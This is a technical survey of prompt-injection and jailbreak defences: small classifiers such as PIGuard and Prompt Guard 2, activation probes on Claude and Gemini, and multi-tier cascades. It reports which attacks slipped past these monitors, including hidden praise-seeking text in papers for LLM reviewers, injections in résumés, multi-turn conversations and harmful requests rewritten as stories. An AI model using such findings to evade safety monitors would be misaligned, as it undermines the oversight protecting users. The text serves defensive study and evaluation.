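A classifier trained on attacks can learn to treat certain words as suspicious in themselves. Many injections tell a model to ignore its instructions, so the classifier may flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a compiler warning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this over-defence in *PIGuard* and trained a classifier to avoid it. They first released the classifier under another name, with a preprint, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), that describes the method in detail.

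Li and Liu's test, NotInject, consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. To find the words, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators removed irrelevant candidates, which left 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked them all.

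The four open classifiers that Li and Liu tested, including the first Prompt Guard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the benign prompts in NotInject. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, and Llama Guard 3 did much better on these prompts but missed too many real attacks.

PIGuard is also a DeBERTa encoder. Li and Liu first trained it on 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections, nearly all from 20 public datasets. They then gave the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so every token it flagged was a false positive. This gave them a list of trigger words without needing one from outside. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and added the prompts to the training data.

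PIGuard averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary harmless prompts, attacks and NotInject, about 30% better than the best earlier open model. The gain may be smaller on harmless prompts written by people. Li and Liu kept NotInject out of the training data, but they used the same model and the same kind of instructions to write both the test prompts and the 1,000 corrective ones. PIGuard may therefore have learned to treat that style of sentence as harmless, as well as the words themselves. A whole subject can also trigger over-defence, as security topics did in Shire and Kim's detectors.

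GPT-4o-mini played a large part in making PIGuard by writing and checking examples, but it did not label the main training set. PIGuard did not learn to reproduce a larger model's verdicts, so it too is compact rather than distilled.

### A linear classifier in a pipeline

PromptScreen uses a much simpler classifier. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, reduce a prompt to its main words in their dictionary forms and give each word or short phrase a weight. In the basic version of this weighting, known as TF-IDF, the weight is

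(occurrences in the prompt) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of prompts in the training collection and *n* the number that contain the term. Words that appear everywhere get almost no weight. A linear support vector machine then multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results for each of three labels: harmless, jailbreak and injection. The label with the highest total wins, and the pipeline blocks the prompt if that label is either kind of attack. This method has no input window, but it ignores nearly all word order.

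Rao and colleagues trained their compact classifier without a teacher model, on more than 28,000 prompts labelled using the original datasets, rules and manual checks. It reached 93.4% accuracy on a held-out test set. Because they treat a harmless prompt as the positive case, their specificity of 96.5% is the share of attacks blocked (1,405 of 1,456). They misread it as proof that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. It blocked 13.0% of them, or about 92 of the roughly 710 that the published percentages imply.

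The full pipeline combines the linear classifier with a database of known attacks and a pair of pre-trained classifiers. It blocked 1,405 attacks, the same number as the linear classifier alone, so on these counts the other stages stopped nothing that the linear classifier had missed. None of the 51 remaining prompts got a harmful answer from the protected model, gpt-oss-20b, and Rao and colleagues report an attack success rate of zero. Much of that result is due to the model itself. When they removed the linear classifier, 719 attacks reached the model and only 15 succeeded. At that rate, about one of the 51 prompts would succeed, so zero successes would be unsurprising.

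The pipeline with the linear classifier added an average delay of 47 seconds per attack prompt, compared with 450 seconds for a pipeline containing ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. It was faster mainly because it left out ShieldGemma, since the pipeline with neither ShieldGemma nor the linear classifier took 30 seconds. Even 47 seconds is far too long for a chatbot, but the linear classifier is very unlikely to be the cause, because a similar word-counting model tested by da Cruz Filho and colleagues took 1.1 milliseconds.

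### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Prompt Guard 2 performed far worse in the SafeReview test than on Meta's benchmark. Xin and colleagues studied authors who hide text in a scientific paper to get a better review from a language model. They trained one model to write such text, rewarding it when the reviewing model gave the paper a higher score. Their own defence retrains the reviewing model. As a baseline, they scanned the papers with Prompt Guard 2 and gave any flagged paper the lowest possible rating.

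They report a false negative rate of at least 88% at all three thresholds they tried, but what the rate measures is unclear. They define it as the share of good papers wrongly rejected, and accordingly accuse Prompt Guard of blocking too much. The numbers do not fit that definition. A higher threshold flags fewer papers, so fewer good papers should be rejected, and yet the reported rate rises from 88.1% to 93.8%. It behaves like the share of hidden instructions that the classifier missed. The reported false positive rate falls as the threshold rises, as the share of clean papers flagged would. The table uses this reading, which is an inference:

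| Threshold | Attacked papers flagged | Clean papers flagged | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 10.6% | 0.270 |
| 0.7 | 8.9% | 8.2% | 0.301 |
| 0.9 | 6.2% | 5.4% | 0.332 |

If this reading is right, Prompt Guard flagged attacked papers hardly more often than clean ones. The correlations between final ratings and human scores, in the last column, support this reading. The correlation was 0.414 without Prompt Guard. Giving the lowest rating to a small, nearly random set of papers would lower it, and the smaller the set, the smaller the drop. It is also unclear which version Xin and colleagues tested, because they name Prompt Guard 2 but link to the first Prompt Guard.

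The most likely cause of the gap between 97.5% and 12% is the narrow task Meta chose for Prompt Guard 2. The classifier is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions, while the SafeReview attacks steer the reviewing model more subtly towards praise. Such text can resemble the claims that authors ordinarily make for their own work, so a classifier that isn't told the text is a submission has little basis for flagging it. The attacking model did not have to learn to evade Prompt Guard, because its reward depended only on the reviewer's score.

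Other results are consistent with this. Shire and Kim's figure of 37% for Prompt Guard 2 came from a varied set of injections. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that the classifier caught 97.3% of attacks collected from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. On a set from the company deepset, however, its F1 was only 0.24. The same page reports a false positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, which suggests that the narrower task reduced over-defence. Mozilla.ai's figures are its own measurements for one toolkit, so they carry less weight than a published study.

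Xin and colleagues give a different explanation, that the hidden text is a tiny part of a long paper. This is less convincing because the classifier saw one window at a time, and the attacking model's text, at most 256 tokens, would fill up to half a window if it stayed together. Dilution could matter if the sentences were scattered through the paper, because each window would then contain much less of the attack. The number of windows probably explains many of the false alarms. With 27 independent windows, a false positive rate of 0.4% per window is enough to flag 10.6% of clean papers.

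Scientific prose may also differ from the text on which Meta trained the classifier. Running Prompt Guard on the attack sentences alone, and then on the same papers with explicit override instructions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on an application's own prompts, which could help with the unfamiliar prose but would not give the classifier information about whose instructions it is processing. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) generates training examples that take the application's context into account, and reports that a classifier trained on them produces far fewer false positives and false negatives on the paper's own context-aware tests. For subtler attacks, Chennabasappa and colleagues add a large language model that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, but this adds much more delay.

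## Probes that read the protected model's own activations

Prompt Guard and the other classifiers described so far are separate programs that have to process all the text themselves, even though the protected model processes the same text to answer. An activation probe reuses the computation the protected model has already done.

Like the encoders behind Prompt Guard, the protected model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. A single activation seldom has an obvious meaning, but a weighted sum of many can indicate what a text is about or whether it contains a request for something harmful.

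### The linear probe and its cost

A linear probe computes such a weighted sum at each token. If *xₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *b* a constant, the probe's logit and score are

*zₜ* = *w* · *xₜ* + *b* and *sₜ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*)).

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, the logit is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* and leaves the protected model unchanged.

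Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer into one list. They illustrate the computation required with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. If the 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a probe on it would have 188,416 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's figure excludes computing the activations, because the protected model does that anyway.

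*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. Anthropic found that a classifier that small could be useful.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it must score every token, but the training data have only one label per exchange. The simplest solution is to give every token the label of its exchange. But suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, then one turns to weapons and the other stays harmless. The tokens of the shared opening are labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe minimises its loss by scoring them 0.5, although nothing in the opening is harmful.

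Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the logits over a sliding window of the latest *M* tokens,

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋ₘ₊₁*) / *M* (with *m* = *M*),

and set *M* to 16. If one token has a logit of 10 and the other 15 have logits of −2, the average is −1.25, so a single odd token does not cause a false alarm. In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into the previous average. The software then has to store one number instead of the last 16 logits.

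They also weight the tokens unequally in the loss. For an exchange with label *y*, the loss is

*L* = Σₜ *aₜ* ℓ(*y*, *s̄ₜ*), where *aₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z̄ⱼ*/τ).

Here *s̄ₜ* is the score computed from the averaged logit, ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy, and both sums start at the first token with a full window behind it. The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens.

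In a harmful exchange with just three averaged logits, −4 and −4 for the opening and 3 for the harmful part, the last token has 99.8% of the weight. The probe therefore incurs almost no loss for scoring the opening as harmless, even though the whole exchange is labelled harmful. Low scores across the entire exchange would still be penalised, because the weights always add up to 1, and three equally low logits would each have a third of the weight. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any token that the probe wrongly scores as harmful, which suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

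Both changes reduced the attack success rate in their experiments, and the combination worked best. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. They also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. This resembles how the system operates, but training then adjusts the probe through only one token at a time, and the resulting probes let more attacks succeed.

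### Anthropic's test on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations. They trained it on about a quarter of their available exchanges, after finding that more data did not help. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people recruited to attack the system, had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. An attack counted as successful if a language model graded the answer as harmful and the classifier never flagged it.

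Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that used activations from all layers, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. With thresholds set so that every classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for this. Setting thresholds on general conversation can miss this problem, because two classifiers that refuse the same small share of WildChat conversations can still differ in how often they block harmless questions from biology students.

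The 1.4% may also be too low. A flag near the end of an answer counts as a successful defence, even if the user has already read most of the harmful content. The attacks were recordings, so attackers could not revise them in response to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the probe on much longer ones.

### Why averaging fails on very long prompts

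*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main problem was prompt length, because the model accepts about a million tokens. The probes read only the prompt's activations, from one layer in the middle of the model.

The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Activations for million-token prompts do not fit in accelerator memory, and adding long prompts to the training set made training cost 22 times as much. The team therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They tested this by placing short requests before, after or between large amounts of public code to bring the prompts close to the maximum length.

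The simplest probe in the study takes the average over all *n* tokens of the prompt,

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *xⱼ*,

and compares it with a threshold. Suppose that each token of a 100-token attack contributes 5 and each token of ordinary code contributes −1. On its own, the attack scores 5. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average is −0.999, practically the same as for code alone. This probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

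An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It computes a relevance *rⱼ* and a value *vⱼ* for each token and takes a weighted average,

score = Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*) *vⱼ* / Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*).

The full version adds up several such averages, but the probe still missed 87.88% of the long attacks. If each attack token has a relevance of 5 and each code token a relevance of 0, 100 attack tokens get 99% of the weight alongside 100 tokens of code, but only 1.6% alongside 900,000. The probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues at one point describe it as flagging too much on long prompts.

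### Maxima and rolling means

One remedy is to use the highest value in the prompt instead of an average,

score = maxⱼ *vⱼ*.

Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax because the full version adds up several maxima, each with its own learned weights. Adding more code to a prompt cannot lower a maximum, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra window did when Xin and colleagues scanned scientific papers with Prompt Guard. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe and then replaced its averages with maxima, the probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

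The probe they selected for further work combines both ideas. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, and then the maximum over all the windows:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*) *vⱼ* / Σⱼ exp(*rⱼ*) ], with *j* running over the 10 tokens that end at *t*.

Some windows lie entirely inside the harmful request, so the surrounding code doesn't affect their averages. An isolated high value usually matters less than in MultiMax, because the probe averages it with its neighbours. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts.

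The table compares it with other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues instructed to act as a classifier. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model turned into stories.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 1.05% |
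| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 0.3% |
| Attention, maximum at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 3.94% | 1.88% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 0.3% |

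The selected probe performs almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without the extra training compute. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and tested about 2,500 probe designs, also led to a design that takes maxima. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and the best design's advantage over the average-based linear probe was over 13 times the typical gain from picking a good start.

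The 3.03% applies to one choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack. In an earlier version, they treated it as fifty times as serious. With that weighting, the selected probe flagged 0.21% of short harmless prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 9.96% of the long attacks and 69.61% of the rewritten ones. Even 0.21% is higher than the 0.1% at which Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers, though the prompts were different.

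### Attacks that the probes still missed

The new designs solved the problem of length better than the others. The selected probe missed 26.25% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and it flagged 11.48% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. The second figure is imprecise because the published percentages imply that the test set had only 61 of these harmless conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. The two designs in the table that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks flagged more than 70% of the harmless conversations.

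The probe missed 8.58% of short attacks written plainly, but only 2.41% of the same attacks with public jailbreak methods applied. The jailbreaks may have made the prompts stand out more.

Stories were much harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work each harmful request into a narrative, and another model checked that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. They call this set adaptive, but each prompt is a single rewrite that was not revised in response to the defence. They had first tried giving the attacking model up to ten rounds of feedback, but this worked no better than the same number of independent first attempts. A skilled person might make better use of the feedback. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

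*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptively attacked ones. Even the highest-scoring attacked prompt was well below the threshold, so lowering the threshold a little would not have caught any of them.

These miss rates are not comparable with the much lower 1.4% in Anthropic's test. Kramár and colleagues count every attack that the probe lets through, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count only those that also drew a harmful answer from the model. Anthropic's probe could read that answer as well as the prompt, and it used every layer. The tests also cover different subjects, and a request for help with a cyberattack can closely resemble a programmer's question about securing a website.

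Google DeepMind nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier, so probes are a natural first tier in a cascade.

### Harmful meaning or alarming words

A probe reads the model's internal representation of a request, so it may depend less on trigger words than a small text classifier does. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and another asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four open models and tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931,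 compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from a different source. On OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes had therefore partly learned to detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, found that simple word-counting classifiers matched probes and that both failed on new kinds of data.

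Tsatsos's probes learned from a few hundred prompts, so these rates do not apply to Anthropic's probe, which had far more training data. The same tendency could still explain why that probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The choice of layer matters too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on an early layer mostly detected the topic. It distinguished two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643.

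It is also unclear how much activations reveal that a second reading of the text would not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a prompt injection or a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's computations from the original conversation, while others used computations from a rerun in which the researchers had reworded the conversation, changed its format or added a system prompt. Access to the original computations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. This suggests that a probe's main advantage is avoiding the extra computation of a second reading. However, the monitors were small trainable additions to the model and more powerful than linear probes, so the result may not hold for simpler monitors.

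### Access to the model, and moving to a new one

A probe reads the protected model's activations, so an application developer who receives only text from a model provider cannot build one. Probes are an option for companies that run their own models and for people who run open ones.

A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) explains that models differ in the number of layers and activations per layer. Even two models of the same size can represent the same information with different combinations of activations, so the weights learned on one are meaningless on the other. Fitting a probe's weights takes little compute, but each time the model changes, the developer normally needs labelled examples and has to choose a layer, then train and test a new probe.

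A probe trained on one model can still work on a closely related one without retraining. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Further training had rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on OR-Bench.

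The thresholds transferred less well. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts, so it can stay the same while all the scores shift. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who reuses a probe therefore has to measure its false positive rate again and reset the threshold.

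For unrelated models, Bakker and Louizos replace the activations with a description that has the same form in every model. They choose a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors, and measure the angle between the activations for a new text, *u*, and those for each anchor, *v*:

angle = arccos( *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖) ),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists can run on another model once that model has processed the anchors, and nobody has to label any of them.

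They tested the method by distilling Llama Guard 3 into the probes. Llama Guard 3 labelled the models' answers to prompts from two public collections as safe or unsafe, and they trained the probes to reproduce these labels. The table gives the average AUROC across six open models.

| Collection | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
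| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

The last column gives results for the source probe that had transferred best among the other five models. Anchoring reduced performance only slightly on the original model, but moving to another model reduced it considerably more, especially on BeaverTails. Llama Guard also produced the test labels, so the figures measure only agreement with the teacher.

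## How tiers are combined and what a cascade can catch

Few of the small classifiers and probes described so far are accurate enough to refuse requests on their own, so developers pair them with larger ones. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the two and whether both make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to combine two classifiers

A system can block a request if any classifier flags it. Each classifier then checks all the traffic, and an attack has to get past every one of them. But false alarms accumulate, because the system also refuses every harmless request that any classifier flags by mistake.

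A cascade escalates only the doubtful cases, which Kramár and colleagues define with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If *s* is tier 1's score, the system

- passes the request if *s* ≤ τ₁,
- escalates it to tier 2, whose verdict is final, if τ₁ < *s* < τ₂,
- blocks it if *s* ≥ τ₂.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, a prompt that scores 0.1 goes straight to the protected model, one that scores 0.97 is refused, and one that scores 0.6 goes to tier 2. Some cascades have no upper threshold, so tier 1 can pass prompts but never block them.

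A system can also average the classifiers' scores, which makes it an ensemble. With logits *z*₁ and *z*₂ and a weight α between 0 and 1, the combined logit is

*z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂.

If a probe gives a logit of 3 and a text classifier gives −1, averaging them with equal weights produces a logit of 1, or a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble would block the request. A cascade that escalated the request to the text classifier would follow that classifier's decision and let it through.

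### The cost of a cascade and the attacks it stops

If tier 1 costs *c*₁ per request, tier 2 costs *c*₂ and the escalation rate is *e*, the expected cost per request is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* *c*₂.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them attacks, tier 1 flagged 95 attacks and 4,995 harmless requests. In a cascade, it escalates these 5,090 requests (5.1% of the traffic) to tier 2 instead of refusing them. If tier 2 confirms 90% of the escalated attacks and 1% of the escalated harmless requests, the cascade stops 85.5 attacks on average and blocks about 50 harmless requests. If tier 1 uses 1 unit of compute per request and tier 2 uses 20, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.0509 × 20, or about 2 units per request.

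The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that the two classifiers' errors are independent, which would mean that tier 2 has the same error rates on escalated requests as on all traffic.

| Arrangement | Attacks stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 alone | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Tier 2 alone | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 20 |
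| Block if either flags | 99.5 | 5,944 | 1.6% | 21 |
| Cascade | 85.5 | 50 | 63% | 2 |

Compared with tier 2 alone, the cascade stops 4.5 fewer attacks, but it blocks a twentieth as many harmless requests and uses a tenth of the compute. The table has no row for averaging because the result depends on the classifiers' scores, not just their error rates.

Adding an upper threshold would save tier 2 little work here. Only 95 of the 5,090 escalated requests are attacks, so even if tier 1 blocked all of them, the number of requests tier 2 examines would fall by less than 2%. The advantage of an upper threshold is that tier 1 can block an obvious attack that tier 2 would have let through.

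The formula also shows where a developer can save money. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, tier 1 was about a third the size of tier 2 and escalated about 10% of the traffic. Tier 1 accounted for about 77% of the total cost. This agrees with the formula, which gives a total of 1.3 units if tier 1 costs 1 unit and tier 2 costs 3. Lowering the escalation rate could therefore save at most about 23%. Replacing tier 1 with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, would save far more.

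Tier 2 can correct tier 1's false alarms but not its misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set tier 1's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data, and set tier 2's threshold to limit refusals.

### When both tiers make the same mistakes

Tier 2 never sees an attack that tier 1 has passed. In a cascade without an upper threshold, the overall block rate is therefore

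*b* = *b*₁ × *b*₂,

where *b*₁ is the share of attacks that tier 1 escalates and *b*₂ is the share of those escalated attacks that tier 2 confirms. In the example this is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Even a perfect tier 2 could only raise it to 95%.

Misses add up in a cascade because tier 2 receives only the attacks that tier 1 flags. Tier 1 misses 5% of attacks, and tier 2 misses 10% of those it receives. Out of 100 attacks, tier 1 misses 5 and tier 2 misses 9.5 of the remaining 95, for a total of 14.5. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.5%, which greatly understates how many attacks get through.

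Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if a flag from either classifier is enough to block a request and the errors are independent. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that both classifiers miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If the tiers' misses are uncorrelated, 0.5% of attacks in the example get past every tier. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 2.5%, five times as many. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to miss the same attacks. In the pipeline that Rao and colleagues tested, the extra stages stopped no attacks that the linear classifier had missed.

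Shared misses do less harm in a cascade. If tier 2 would also have missed the five attacks that tier 1 misses, the cascade stops 90 attacks, as many as tier 2 alone. The more harmful errors are the attacks that tier 1 passes but tier 2 would have caught.

Shared false alarms are a bigger problem. The only harmless requests that reach tier 2 are those tier 1 has already mistaken for attacks, so tier 2 will probably flag a larger share of them than it would of ordinary traffic. If it flagged 10% instead of 1%, the cascade would block about 500 harmless requests instead of 50. A developer therefore has to measure tier 2's false positive rate on escalated requests.

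### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

Averaging also works best when the classifiers make different mistakes. If two scores each contain random error with variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Independent errors halve the variance, while identical errors leave it unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of the probe and the two text classifiers from their experiment on recorded attacks. Averaging the outputs of the probe and the larger text classifier, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, let the fewest attacks succeed, substantially fewer than either alone. Averaging the outputs of the two text classifiers improved results only modestly, although that pair uses more compute.

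The paper attributes the difference to rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the probe may have found signals in the activations that the text classifiers did not use. The correlation is only indirect evidence of independent errors, because two accurate classifiers will also agree when both are right. The reduction in successful attacks is more direct evidence.

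The researchers chose the weight α for each pair to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weight explains little of the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues combined averaging with a cascade, because running both classifiers on every exchange would save no compute. The probe scores every exchange, and the text classifier runs only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The system then averages the two logits instead of using the text classifier's logit alone. Fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against this system than against the text classifier alone, and it used about a hundredth of the compute.

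The probe uses almost no compute, so a hundredfold reduction in compute implies that it escalates about 1% of traffic to the text classifier. In Anthropic's production system, which uses the same arrangement, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. That implies about an eighteenfold reduction compared with running the text classifier on all traffic.

### Escalating uncertain cases to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with both thresholds, using their selected probe as tier 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as tier 2. They compared systems by weighted error, which averages the miss rates and false positive rates on their test sets with the same weights they used to set the probes' thresholds. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. A cascade that escalated about 8% of cases had a lower error than either.

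Escalating a random 8% of cases would have reduced the probe's error only to 2.59%. The rest of the improvement comes from choosing which cases to escalate. Flash decides the cases with middling probe scores, where the probe is least reliable, and the probe decides the others, including some that Flash gets wrong. This is why sending more cases to Flash, beyond the best setting, raised the error again.

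To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a system that escalated every case to Flash. They then gradually let the probe decide more cases itself, passing those with the lowest scores and blocking those with the highest. At each step they moved whichever threshold added the least error per Flash run saved. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, as tier 2, but Flash performed better at any given cost.

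The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the ranking. The intervals also measure different things. The probe's shows how much the result would vary if they trained another hundred probes and picked the best, while Flash's shows the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. They also plotted results for many threshold settings directly on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but picking the best point on such a curve still favours the cascade.

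The cost saving is much clearer. The paper reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It gives the escalation rate at the most accurate setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Even at 8%, the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if the escalated prompts were of average length.

### A cascade for injections in résumés

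Some job applicants hide instructions in their résumés to make a screening model rate them highly, a form of indirect prompt injection. In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026) describe a cascade developed at the job site Indeed to detect these injections.

Tier 1 is Sentinel-v2, an existing injection detector with 598 million parameters, which the team fine-tuned for résumés. They used a language model to expand nearly 800 example injections into 10,000, and inserted them into real résumés. Tier 1 is compact but not distilled, because they trained it without a teacher model. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on one graphics card and raised the share of injections caught on a synthetic test set from 2% to 95%. The team then lowered the threshold until tier 1 caught 99%, and sent every résumé it flagged to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

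The system was also tested on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained injections. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages. The costs include only GPT-5-mini fees.

| System | Injections caught (of 168) | Harmless résumés flagged (of 1,777) | Average delay | Cost per million résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 alone, default threshold | 149 | 10 | 29 ms | – |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 166 | 7 | 2,441 ms | $389 |
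| Cascade | 165 | 3 | 115 ms | $13.70 |

The cascade caught 98.2% of the real injections and 98.1% of the synthetic ones. It caught one fewer real injection than GPT-5-mini alone but raised fewer than half as many false alarms, because the system flags a harmless résumé only if both tiers flag it.

At its lowered threshold, tier 1 flagged 3.52% of the harmless résumés. Its escalation rate in live use would be almost the same, because the team found injections in only about one résumé in 10,000. Replacing money with time in the cost formula gives an average delay of 29 + 0.0352 × 2,441 = 115 ms. Most résumés take about 30 ms, but the escalated ones also wait for GPT-5-mini, and the slowest 1% take about 3.4 seconds or more. Such a delay matters less for a stored résumé than for a chatbot's answer.

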